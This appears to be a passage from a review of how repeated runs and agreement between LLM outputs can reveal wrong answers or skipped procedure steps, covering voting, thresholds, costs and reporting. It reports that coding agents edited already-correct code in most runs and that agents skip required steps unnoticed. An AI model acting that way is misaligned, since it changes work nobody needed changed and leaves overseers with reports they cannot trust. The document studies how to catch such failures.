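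The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, 500 software repairs and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. Across these settings, variance made up a larger share of the error when the reasoning was longer or the agent took more actions.

Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could have caused this. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs had a clearly higher share of variance but about the same accuracy.

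As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, variance's share of error fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the results were very noisy. The team separately trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a step-by-step optimisation method. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance.

Averaging several answers reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged. For averages of up to 32 answers, drawn from 320 o4-mini answers to each GPQA question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged.

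#### The criticism and the reply

Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that the experiments offered little evidence about this, and that "incoherence" was a misleading name for what they measured. Because the measure is a ratio, a model that always returns the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. A nearly perfect model also counts as very incoherent if its rare errors vary.

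They also accused the paper of selective emphasis, because the share of variance had stayed the same or fallen in most of the experiments on model size. Another critic questioned the comparison of long and short runs, because a long argument can make a plausible case for more of the options than a short one, which may be able to justify only one or two. The longer runs would then vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering it.

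One of the researchers accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and overstated. The researcher agreed that the measure covers only the makeup of the errors, but defended the link with task length as "extremely robust" and argued that scale does not reliably make errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues revised the post to describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as inconsistent.

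The objection about ratios matters most for the repeated-runs test, because a tester needs to know how many bad cases will go unnoticed, and variance's share of the error can rise simply because bias has fallen faster. The objection about long arguments matters less. Failures on tasks that take a lot of reasoning are more likely to show up as disagreement between runs, and a tester can use that correlation whatever causes it. But slips also accumulate on those tasks, so the noise floor is probably higher.

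#### Why the two findings can both be true

Althoubi's collision index uses only wrong answers, whereas variance is calculated from all answers. A question that the model gets right in some runs and wrong in others therefore has high variance even if all the wrong answers are identical, so the two measures can rise together, as in this invented example. Bias and variance are calculated by scoring each option 1 if the run chose it and 0 if not, then adding up the squared differences.

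| Ten runs on one question | Collision index | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 4 give one wrong answer, 4 give another | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 40% |
| 6 right, 4 give the same wrong answer | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |

From the first row to the second, the model becomes more accurate and its wrong answers become more concentrated, but variance still accounts for a larger share of the error.

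The two studies also differ in that Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, whereas Hägele and colleagues mostly compared longer and shorter reasoning in models that were already reasoning. When they raised the amount of reasoning through the models' settings, variance's share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. That test is closer to Althoubi's experiment, and its result was in the same direction.

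So the findings don't conflict, though neither study calculated both measures on the same runs. A tester would also notice the problem in both rows of the table, because the runs disagree. The dangerous case is when all ten runs give the same wrong answer, so the collision index is 1 and there is no variance. Althoubi dropped the rate of unanimously wrong problems as a measure of concentration because it depends on the model's accuracy. That was reasonable for comparing the two modes, but that rate is the number a tester would most like to have.

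### Coding agents that fail every time

Agents can also fail consistently, depending on how consistency is defined. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 50 software repair tasks each, with five runs per task at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows how often the models submitted a repair, how often it passed the project's tests, and on how many tasks all five runs submitted a repair but none passed.

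| Model | Runs that submitted | Runs that passed | Tasks with five submissions and no passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5's 19 tasks account for 68% of its failed runs. The agent finished every run on these tasks, so monitoring only for completion would have missed the failures.

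But the runs agree only in submitting a repair, so five runs could submit unrelated repairs and still count as consistent. Mehta therefore compared the text of the failed repairs. For GPT-5, the average overlap was 0.27 between repairs of the same task and 0.01 between repairs of different tasks. The corresponding embedding similarities were 0.85 and 0.53. Mehta concludes that the agent keeps producing the same wrong fix because it repeats the same misreading.

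The evidence for that is weaker than it appears. Repairs of the same bug often edit the same file, so they should resemble each other far more than repairs of unrelated bugs, even if they contain different mistakes. Mehta also reports an average similarity of 0.29 across all of GPT-5's submitted repairs. If that figure uses the same measure of text overlap, GPT-5's consistent failures were no more alike than its repairs in general.

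A finer measure might therefore catch some of these failures. An overlap of 0.27 leaves plenty of differences, but successful repairs probably differ a lot too, so comparing text would raise many false alarms. Comparing what the repaired programs do would be better. The tester could run all five on the same inputs and see whether their outputs match, without knowing the right output. Mehta's study doesn't show how many of the 19 tasks this would have flagged.

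The sequence of commands is unlikely to help much with GPT-5, because its command sequences varied a great deal in general, with an average similarity between runs of only 0.07. Shorter runs were slightly more likely to belong to a consistent failure, but the correlation of −0.26 explains only about 7% of the variation.

#### Adding a step to the instructions

In one part of the study, Mehta came closer to testing a procedure by telling GPT-5 to write and run a small failing test before editing any code. Its runs grew from an average of 10.5 steps to 17.2, which suggests it did at least some of the extra work. The success rate hardly changed, at 44.0% compared with 44.4%, but the number of consistent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16. Telling it to first explain its understanding of the bug raised the success rate only to 46.0%. A model that has misread the bug report can easily write a test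 or an explanation that contains the same misreading.

In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug in advance and gave the agents the original report. The agents should have noticed that nothing needed fixing and submitted nothing. Instead, they edited the correct code in 60–90% of 50 runs, depending on the model. Agreement between those runs would have looked like confirmation that there was a bug.

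### Models that agree across reworded questions

Rewording a question might stop a model from repeating the same error. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. Despite the title, the models answered finance questions, mostly from professional exams, rather than judging other models' work. The researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, such as translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, with three versions of each change. They then compared the answers with the answer to the original question. The study therefore measured agreement across altered versions of a question, not across repeated runs of the same one.

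Of 2,014 errors, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Raising the threshold to perfect consistency reduced the share of all cases that were consistent but wrong only from 5.2% to 5.1%.

This result is less bad than Ding's, because the two percentages measure different things. Ding found that 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong. The comparable figure for Zhang and colleagues is about 6%, because their models answered more than 90% of the cases correctly. High consistency did mean fewer errors, as the error rate was 8.7% overall and 34% among the inconsistent cases. A filter based on agreement would have lowered the error rate by about a third but let most of the errors through.

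In one of the ten changes, the researchers kept the question but varied the reasoning instructions, which is close to an ordinary repeated-runs test. Among the consistent errors in that group, the model gave the same wrong answer every time in 69.7% of cases. This figure covers only errors that already had high consistency.

These results are all about correctness, but they fit the previous section's warning that an answer that stays the same under irrelevant changes is weak evidence that the model followed the procedure.

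### Repairs for repeated errors

Researchers have proposed several ways to catch errors that a model repeats. They all check for wrong answers, so none would reliably catch a model that multiplies x by y and returns the correct 40.

#### Asking a second model

If two models have different misconceptions, one can help expose the other's repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors recurred consistently in another. Their detector, which combines internal signals from both models, found repeated errors better than existing methods in three model families. A tester without access to the models' internals can still compare their answers. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh et al. (2026) report that disagreement between models flagged confident failures that comparing one model's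 own samples missed. They tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers.

Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions was less encouraging. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, or 71%. Chance would have produced about 38%, given how often each model chose each wrong option. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 made the same wrong choice on 6 of 12, too few to rule out chance.

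This doesn't contradict the 9.6%. Tan and colleagues started from all the questions on which one model repeated an error, many of which the other model would have answered correctly or inconsistently. Ding's percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, and those questions were very hard.

Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, 3.54 times as many as independent errors would produce. Some excess is inevitable because a hard question is hard for both models, but it still makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. A second model is most useful when it disagrees, though for a procedure the disagreement also needs checking, since the two models may be reading a vague instruction in different permitted ways.

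#### Using the raw scores

Ma and colleagues looked for a signal that still works when all the samples mean the same thing. They used the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Two tokens with scores of 10 and 8 have probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do two tokens with scores of 3 and 1, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. The conversion therefore discards how high the scores were. Ma and colleagues argue that this information matters, since higher scores may mean that the model was trained on more relevant material.

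*Semantic energy* averages the negative of each chosen token's score over the answer, then combines the results for answers that share a meaning. Lower energy is supposed to mean a more reliable answer. On questions where every sample had the same meaning, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.50 to 0.67 in Chinese and 0.62 in English. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, it rose to 0.59 in Chinese and 0.66 in English. These results are better than chance, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.62 still ranks a random right answer as more suspicious than a random wrong one 38% of the time.

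Raw scores also call for caution, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. The size of the scores is meaningful only if training happened to make it so, and a threshold that works for one model may not work for another. Most testers of commercial models can't see these scores anyway.

Althoubi found a related problem with ordinary token probabilities. When six signals were combined and fitted to Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the written answer counted in the answer's favour with reasoning off but against it with reasoning on. Perhaps the model had already settled on an answer while reasoning, so the probability measured commitment rather than correctness. Althoubi also tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, across eight model configurations and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly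 improved on a plain majority vote.

#### Training the model to vary its answers

Li, Dai and Li changed the model instead of the detector. For each training question, they produced several answers with the same meaning but different wording, and trained the model on all of them. They then trained it to prefer a varied set of answers to a repetitive one. They wanted the model's answers to vary freely in wording when it has learned the answer, and to vary in meaning when it hasn't.

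The table shows how well semantic entropy then detected wrong answers, measured by average AUROC over three sets of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning did not use the varied answers.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Both diversity stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Detection improved for all three models, but about half of the improvement also appeared with ordinary fine-tuning, so not all of it came from the varied answers. Using one of the stages alone made detection slightly worse for Mistral on one set of questions.

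Only someone who can train the model can make this repair, and the tester then has to check that the retrained model still does the original task as well as before. Its runs may also vary more even when it follows the procedure, so the tester would have to measure the noise floor again.

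## Deciding what to do with the result

When runs disagree, the tester has to decide whether and how to act. This depends on how often disagreement means that the model skipped the procedure, which depends on how common skipping is.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and skips the procedure on 100 of them. The tester runs each request three times and flags it if the outputs differ. They differ for half of the requests where the agent skipped the procedure and a tenth of the others.

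| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure skipped | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Procedure followed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 50 of the 140 alarms (36%) are correct, and the model also skips the procedure in 50 of the 860 requests that raise no alarm (6%). The test is still useful, because someone who reads the 140 flagged logs will find 50 skipped procedures, compared with about 14 in 140 logs chosen at random.

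If skipping is rarer, the same test gives much worse alarms:

| Requests skipped per 1,000 | Alarms | Alarms that are right | Skipped among quiet requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 220 | 68% | 19% |
| 100 | 140 | 36% | 6% |
| 10 | 104 | 5% | 0.6% |

With 10 skipped requests, there are about 20 false alarms for every real one. Most of the false alarms come from the noise floor, so clearer instructions would help more than extra runs would.

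Whether to review a request also depends on what a mistake costs. If a review costs $2 and a skipped procedure costs the shop $20 on average, a review pays for itself when the chance of skipping is above 10%, assuming the reviewer always catches it. In the middle row, the shop should review only the alarms. In the bottom row, even the alarms aren't worth reviewing. In the top row, the quiet requests are worth reviewing too, so the shop should review everything and save the cost of the extra runs.

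### Setting a threshold from a small sample

With three runs, the outputs can only all agree, split two to one, or all differ. Ten runs give the tester more choice of cut-off, such as raising an alarm when the agreement share is below 0.9 or only when it is below 0.6. A higher cut-off catches more skipped procedures but causes more false alarms.

To choose one, the tester needs some tasks whose steps a person has checked:

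1. Run a random sample of real tasks exactly as in the planned test.
2. Have someone check the steps by hand without seeing the agreement shares.
3. Count the false alarms and missed cases at each possible threshold, and choose the one with the lowest total cost.
4. Draw a fresh sample and check some of its quiet tasks by hand, to find out how many skipped procedures the chosen threshold misses.

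A formula from Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, gives the smallest useful sample for the last step. To show with confidence 1 − δ that no more than a share α of quiet tasks are bad, the tester needs at least

ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − α)

quiet tasks, all of them good. For a 10% limit at 90% confidence, that is 22 tasks. A 5% limit takes 45 and a 1% limit takes 230. If the tester tries 20 thresholds on the same sample and keeps the best, the 10% limit takes 51 tasks, because one of the 20 could easily pass by luck. Balaji used the formula for wrong answers, but it works equally well for skipped steps.

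These minimums are optimistic because they assume the sample contains no bad cases. In the refund example, 6% of the quiet requests are skipped, which is within the 10% limit, but only about 27% of samples of 22 would contain no skipped requests. If the sample contained one, the tester would need a sample of 38.

Drawing small samples until one passes isn't a solution. In one of Balaji's simulations, with 78 graded problems and a strict target, the method approved a threshold in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of the approved thresholds missed the target, mostly by a small margin. A method can therefore have a very low error rate across all samples and still be wrong most of the times it gives an answer.

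*Pause and Reflect* (2026) instead sets the vote-share threshold to limit the share of all tasks that are both answered and wrong. In the refund example, the equivalent figure for skipping is 5%, because 50 of the 1,000 requests are quiet but skipped. This guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average across possible samples. For a related method on image-and-text tasks, *IntroConformal* (2026) reports that about 200 checked examples were enough for stable results.

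A threshold can also stop working when the tasks change. Balaji applied thresholds from one set of problems to others. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases where the new problems were harder, and in none of the 27 where they were easier. A threshold set on routine refunds therefore needs a new sample before the shop uses it on disputed ones.

### Choosing a response

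The best response depends on why the runs differ, which the follow-up tests described earlier can help to establish.

| Response | Guess | Slip | Ambiguous instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the majority answer | Returns the favourite guess | Works if the slips scatter | Picks the more common reading |
| Decline to answer | Safe until someone finds the cause | Safe, but wastes good runs | Safe, but the problem recurs |
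| Send it to a person | Works if the person redoes the steps | Works, but costs more than voting | Settles that case |
| Clarify the instructions | Helps if the new wording requires a visible result | Helps little | Best |
| Move fixed steps into code | Best | Best | Works once someone has chosen a reading |

#### Voting and declining

Majority voting is the easiest response to automate, but its benefits are easy to overstate. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that voting among five agents cuts a 5% error rate to 0.11%. They work for Lyzr, a company that sells agents, and their calculation assumes that the agents err independently. If all five agents make the same mistake on 1% of tasks, the error rate can't fall below 1%.

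Repeated mistakes are common. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a vote among 30 coding agents would have failed on 23 of 55 tasks, and on at least one task all 30 agents failed.

Even when some runs are right, the vote can choose a wrong one. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B on planning disaster-response work by connecting tools such as flood mapping and damage assessment. On 10–19% of the 183 tasks, at least one sampled plan was correct but the vote chose another. The researchers examined 60 of these winning plans, and 57 had real faults, such as using the wrong tool or sending data to the wrong place.

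Declining to answer avoids this, and in Mehta's study of question-answering agents it raised accuracy far more than voting did for three of the four models. A person who takes over a declined case should see the log and the instructions as well as the conflicting answers, because picking the most plausible answer without them would be another guess.

#### Clarifying and coding

Amazon has tried both of the more permanent repairs on a real procedure. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that diagnoses alarms in the company's warehouses by following a written procedure with 44 decision points. At first, the agent wrote new code every time it reached a decision point. The team then had a model turn each decision point into a fixed program in advance, test it on labelled cases and repair it when it failed.

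On 1,500 past alarms, the fixed programs reduced errors from 1.7% to 0.8% with GLM-4.5-Air and from 2.8% to 1.8% with Qwen3 32B. In production with Qwen3 32B, the median response time fell by 42%. The error rates measure only correctness, but the team also read the logs where the two versions disagreed and found that the original agent sometimes departed from the procedure, for example by using a similar but different measurement or combining figures where the procedure required a check of each item. This is rare direct evidence that disagreement can help a tester find skipped instructions, although the disagreement was between two versions of an agent, not repeated runs of one.

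Four decision points caused almost all the remaining failures in the generated programs. For three of them, neither the instructions nor the examples covered unusual values, and for the fourth, the instruction was ambiguous about the time window for an average. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.6, adding examples raised the share of programs that passed every test case from 94.5% to 96.6%, and clarifying the ambiguous instruction raised it to 99.9%. If an instruction is too vague to produce a reliable program, a model probably won't follow it the same way each time either.

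A model can still skip steps if it decides when to run the code. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) points out that an agent can fail even when every tool is correct, by missing an item, attaching a result to the wrong item or misapplying the final rule. If the procedure is to check eight machine cycles and report the most worn, the code should loop through all eight itself.

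### Voting on each step

Voting on final answers works poorly for long procedures because slips accumulate. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of a slip, there is only about a 30% chance that at least two out of three runs finish without an error. Voting after each step can correct a slip before the next step uses it.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this to an extreme with a system called MAKER. It solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER handles each move as follows:

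1. The software gives the model (GPT-4.1 mini) the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns one move and the new position.
2. The software discards the reply if it is badly formatted or reaches 750 tokens, since both are signs of confusion.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3.
4. The winning position becomes the starting point for the next move.

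If the model is right with probability p and all its errors give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

and the chance of finishing s steps without an error is this number to the power s. Suppose the model makes an error on 0.2% of steps. A lead of two votes would give about a 1.5% chance of completing the million steps, while a lead of three would give 99%.

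The expected cost is approximately

c × s × k / (v(2p − 1))

where c is the cost of one call and v is the share of replies that the software keeps. With an error rate of 0.2% and no discarded replies, that is about 3.2 million calls. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of s, so a procedure twice as long costs only slightly more than twice as much. Putting several steps in each call is much worse, because a vote then counts only if the whole block is right, and the cost rises exponentially with the size of the block.

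MAKER finished without an error. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could have done the same, but they wanted to test whether a model could carry out a very long procedure. The result comes close to measuring adherence because the strategy allows only one next move and the software prompts the model for every move. The model can't skip a move, though it could still guess one.

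#### Why the errors must not coincide

Step voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one at every step. This held for the Towers of Hanoi. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times. But one step in the full run took 18 votes. In the wrong replies printed in the paper for that step, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

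Less regular puzzles have more such steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap ends along a row. The puzzle takes 255 moves with 15 checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 with step voting solved it in 100% of attempts with 14 of each colour and 96% with 16, but in none with 15. At 15, the model made the same error on a few hard steps more often than it got them right, and one such step is enough to make a run fail. It had not learned anything different about the rules for that size. On a smaller version, its typical error was to add an extra checker when copying a long row of one colour.

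LEAD, their alternative, takes several samples for each step and accepts the answer if they all match. If they differ, the model works out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system chooses the answer for the current step by a vote among those longer attempts. LEAD solved the 15-checker puzzle every time, but used about 7.8 million tokens per solution instead of 1.4 million. With 12 checkers of each colour, it raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56%.

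The extra work starts only when samples disagree, so LEAD has the same weakness as the repeated-runs test. With 17 of each colour, GPT-5.2's samples agreed on wrong moves so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to use 70 votes per step instead of 17. With 70 votes, the success rate was 80% and each solution took about 44 million tokens.

Browsing the web is even less regular. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b vote on each click or search. On one benchmark, ten votes per step raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2% but used nearly ten times as many tokens. On another, with longer tasks, 20 votes lowered it from 22.6% to 15.1%. The researchers suggest that votes were split between differently worded versions of the same action. Asking the model to choose among the proposed actions worked better on average, but the model sometimes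 overruled a correct consensus, so they recommend asking it only when the votes are divided.

Splitting a procedure can also lose information between the steps. MAKER passes on the complete position, which is all the next step needs. In the *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) experiment, the agents at each stage of a customer's case received only a written summary from the previous stage, without its tool results or conversation. According to the paper's subtitle, this kind of division "degrades policy compliance". If the summary of a refund request reads "customer eligible", the next agent can't tell whether anyone ran the eligibility check.

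### Stopping early

Running a task k times takes k times as much compute as running it once, unless the tester stops early. Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a well-known way to do this. According to *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026), the method applies a statistical test to the running majority after each new answer. The test estimates the probability that the leading answer really is more common than the runner-up, and sampling stops when this probability is high enough. With a 95% threshold and no prior preference for either answer, four matching runs are enough, or seven runs if one differs.

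According to *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), this rule needed up to 7.9 times fewer samples and reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%. The rule in *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's confidence in each answer. Across five reasoning benchmarks, it reduced the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of full voting. The runs must happen one after another, though, so a tester who saves money this way may wait longer for the result.

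These savings apply to finding the most common answer, and they help a tester looking for skipped steps much less. If a model is guessing and gives its most common answer 90% of the time, four runs will all give that answer 66% of the time, and the rule would then stop before any disagreement appeared. For detection, it makes more sense to stop at the first disagreement, since that is enough to raise the alarm. But the runs agree on most tasks, so in the refund example this could save at most 140 of the 3,000 runs.

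Stopping rules with strict guarantees may not save any runs. The rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) needs at least 53 runs before it can stop at 95% confidence, even if every run gives the same answer, but the study allowed at most 20 runs per question.

Another way to use fewer runs is to make them less alike. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) has a model solve a problem once in words and once by writing a program. If the answers match, sampling can stop there. Agreement between two methods is better evidence of a correct answer than agreement between two runs of one method, but it doesn't show that the solution in words followed the required steps.

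### When a direct check is cheaper

The 2,000 extra runs in the refund example would cost $260 at the 13 cents a call that Street paid in his pump-settings study. Reviewing the 140 alarms at $2 each adds $280, so finding 50 skipped procedures costs $540. Reading logs at random to find 50 would take about 500 reviews and cost $1,000. The extra runs are therefore worth buying when a person does the checking, but random reading is cheaper if a review costs less than about 72 cents.

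A program that reads the logs usually costs far less than that. If the procedure requires an eligibility check before a refund, a script can check the order of the two calls with only one run per request. A script that takes $200 of developer time becomes cheaper than two extra runs per request after about 770 requests. It also catches the 50 cases that the repeated runs missed, provided the skipped step normally makes a tool call. Kujanpää and colleagues' fixed programs log their version, inputs and outputs on every call, which makes this kind of check easy.

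Checking intermediate values also takes little computing time when a program can recalculate them, as it can for the five arithmetic steps. For code, running the project's tests takes a little computing time and no further model calls. Tests check correctness better than comparing several repairs does, but they don't show whether the agent followed the procedure, because a repair can pass every test even if the agent ignored an instruction to reproduce the bug first.

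Asking a second model to read the log takes one extra call instead of two or more, but it isn't always a stronger check. Chen and colleagues gave a model the tools' specifications and had it review the plans chosen by vote. The reviewer corrected 90 wrong choices but overturned 175 correct ones. The tester should try such a reviewer on the hand-checked sample before relying on it.

Repeated runs are still the better choice when the work leaves no record, or when nobody has yet listed the required steps. They are less suitable for finding the exact step that caused a failure in a long task. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) found that replaying coding agents often enough to do this was too expensive to be practical.

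### What to report

A report of a repeated-runs test should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat it and to judge what a disagreement means. Describing the intended method isn't enough. Chen and colleagues examined a planning method that was nominally a tree search, in which later attempts should build on earlier ones, but in their configuration every attempt was independent. The method found correct plans for 153 tasks, compared with 139 for ordinary sampling, but ordinary sampling with the method's prompt found them for 154. The prompt had made the difference, and readers of a report that gave only the method's name would have credited the search.

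The report should state:

- the model's exact version, the date, and whether any run used a fallback model
- the full prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, tools and token limit, and any settings that the provider ignored or didn't allow
- the number of inputs and of runs per input, the rule for stopping early, and how many runs failed or gave no readable answer
- what counted as the same answer or the same sequence of actions, and who or what made that judgement
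- the noise floor, with the control task and the number of inputs used to measure it
- the alarm threshold, and whether the tester chose it before seeing the results
- how the tester verified adherence, on how many tasks, and how many skipped procedures turned up among the quiet ones as well as the alarms

If nobody verified adherence, the report should say so and describe the result as a rate of disagreement, not a rate of skipped procedures.
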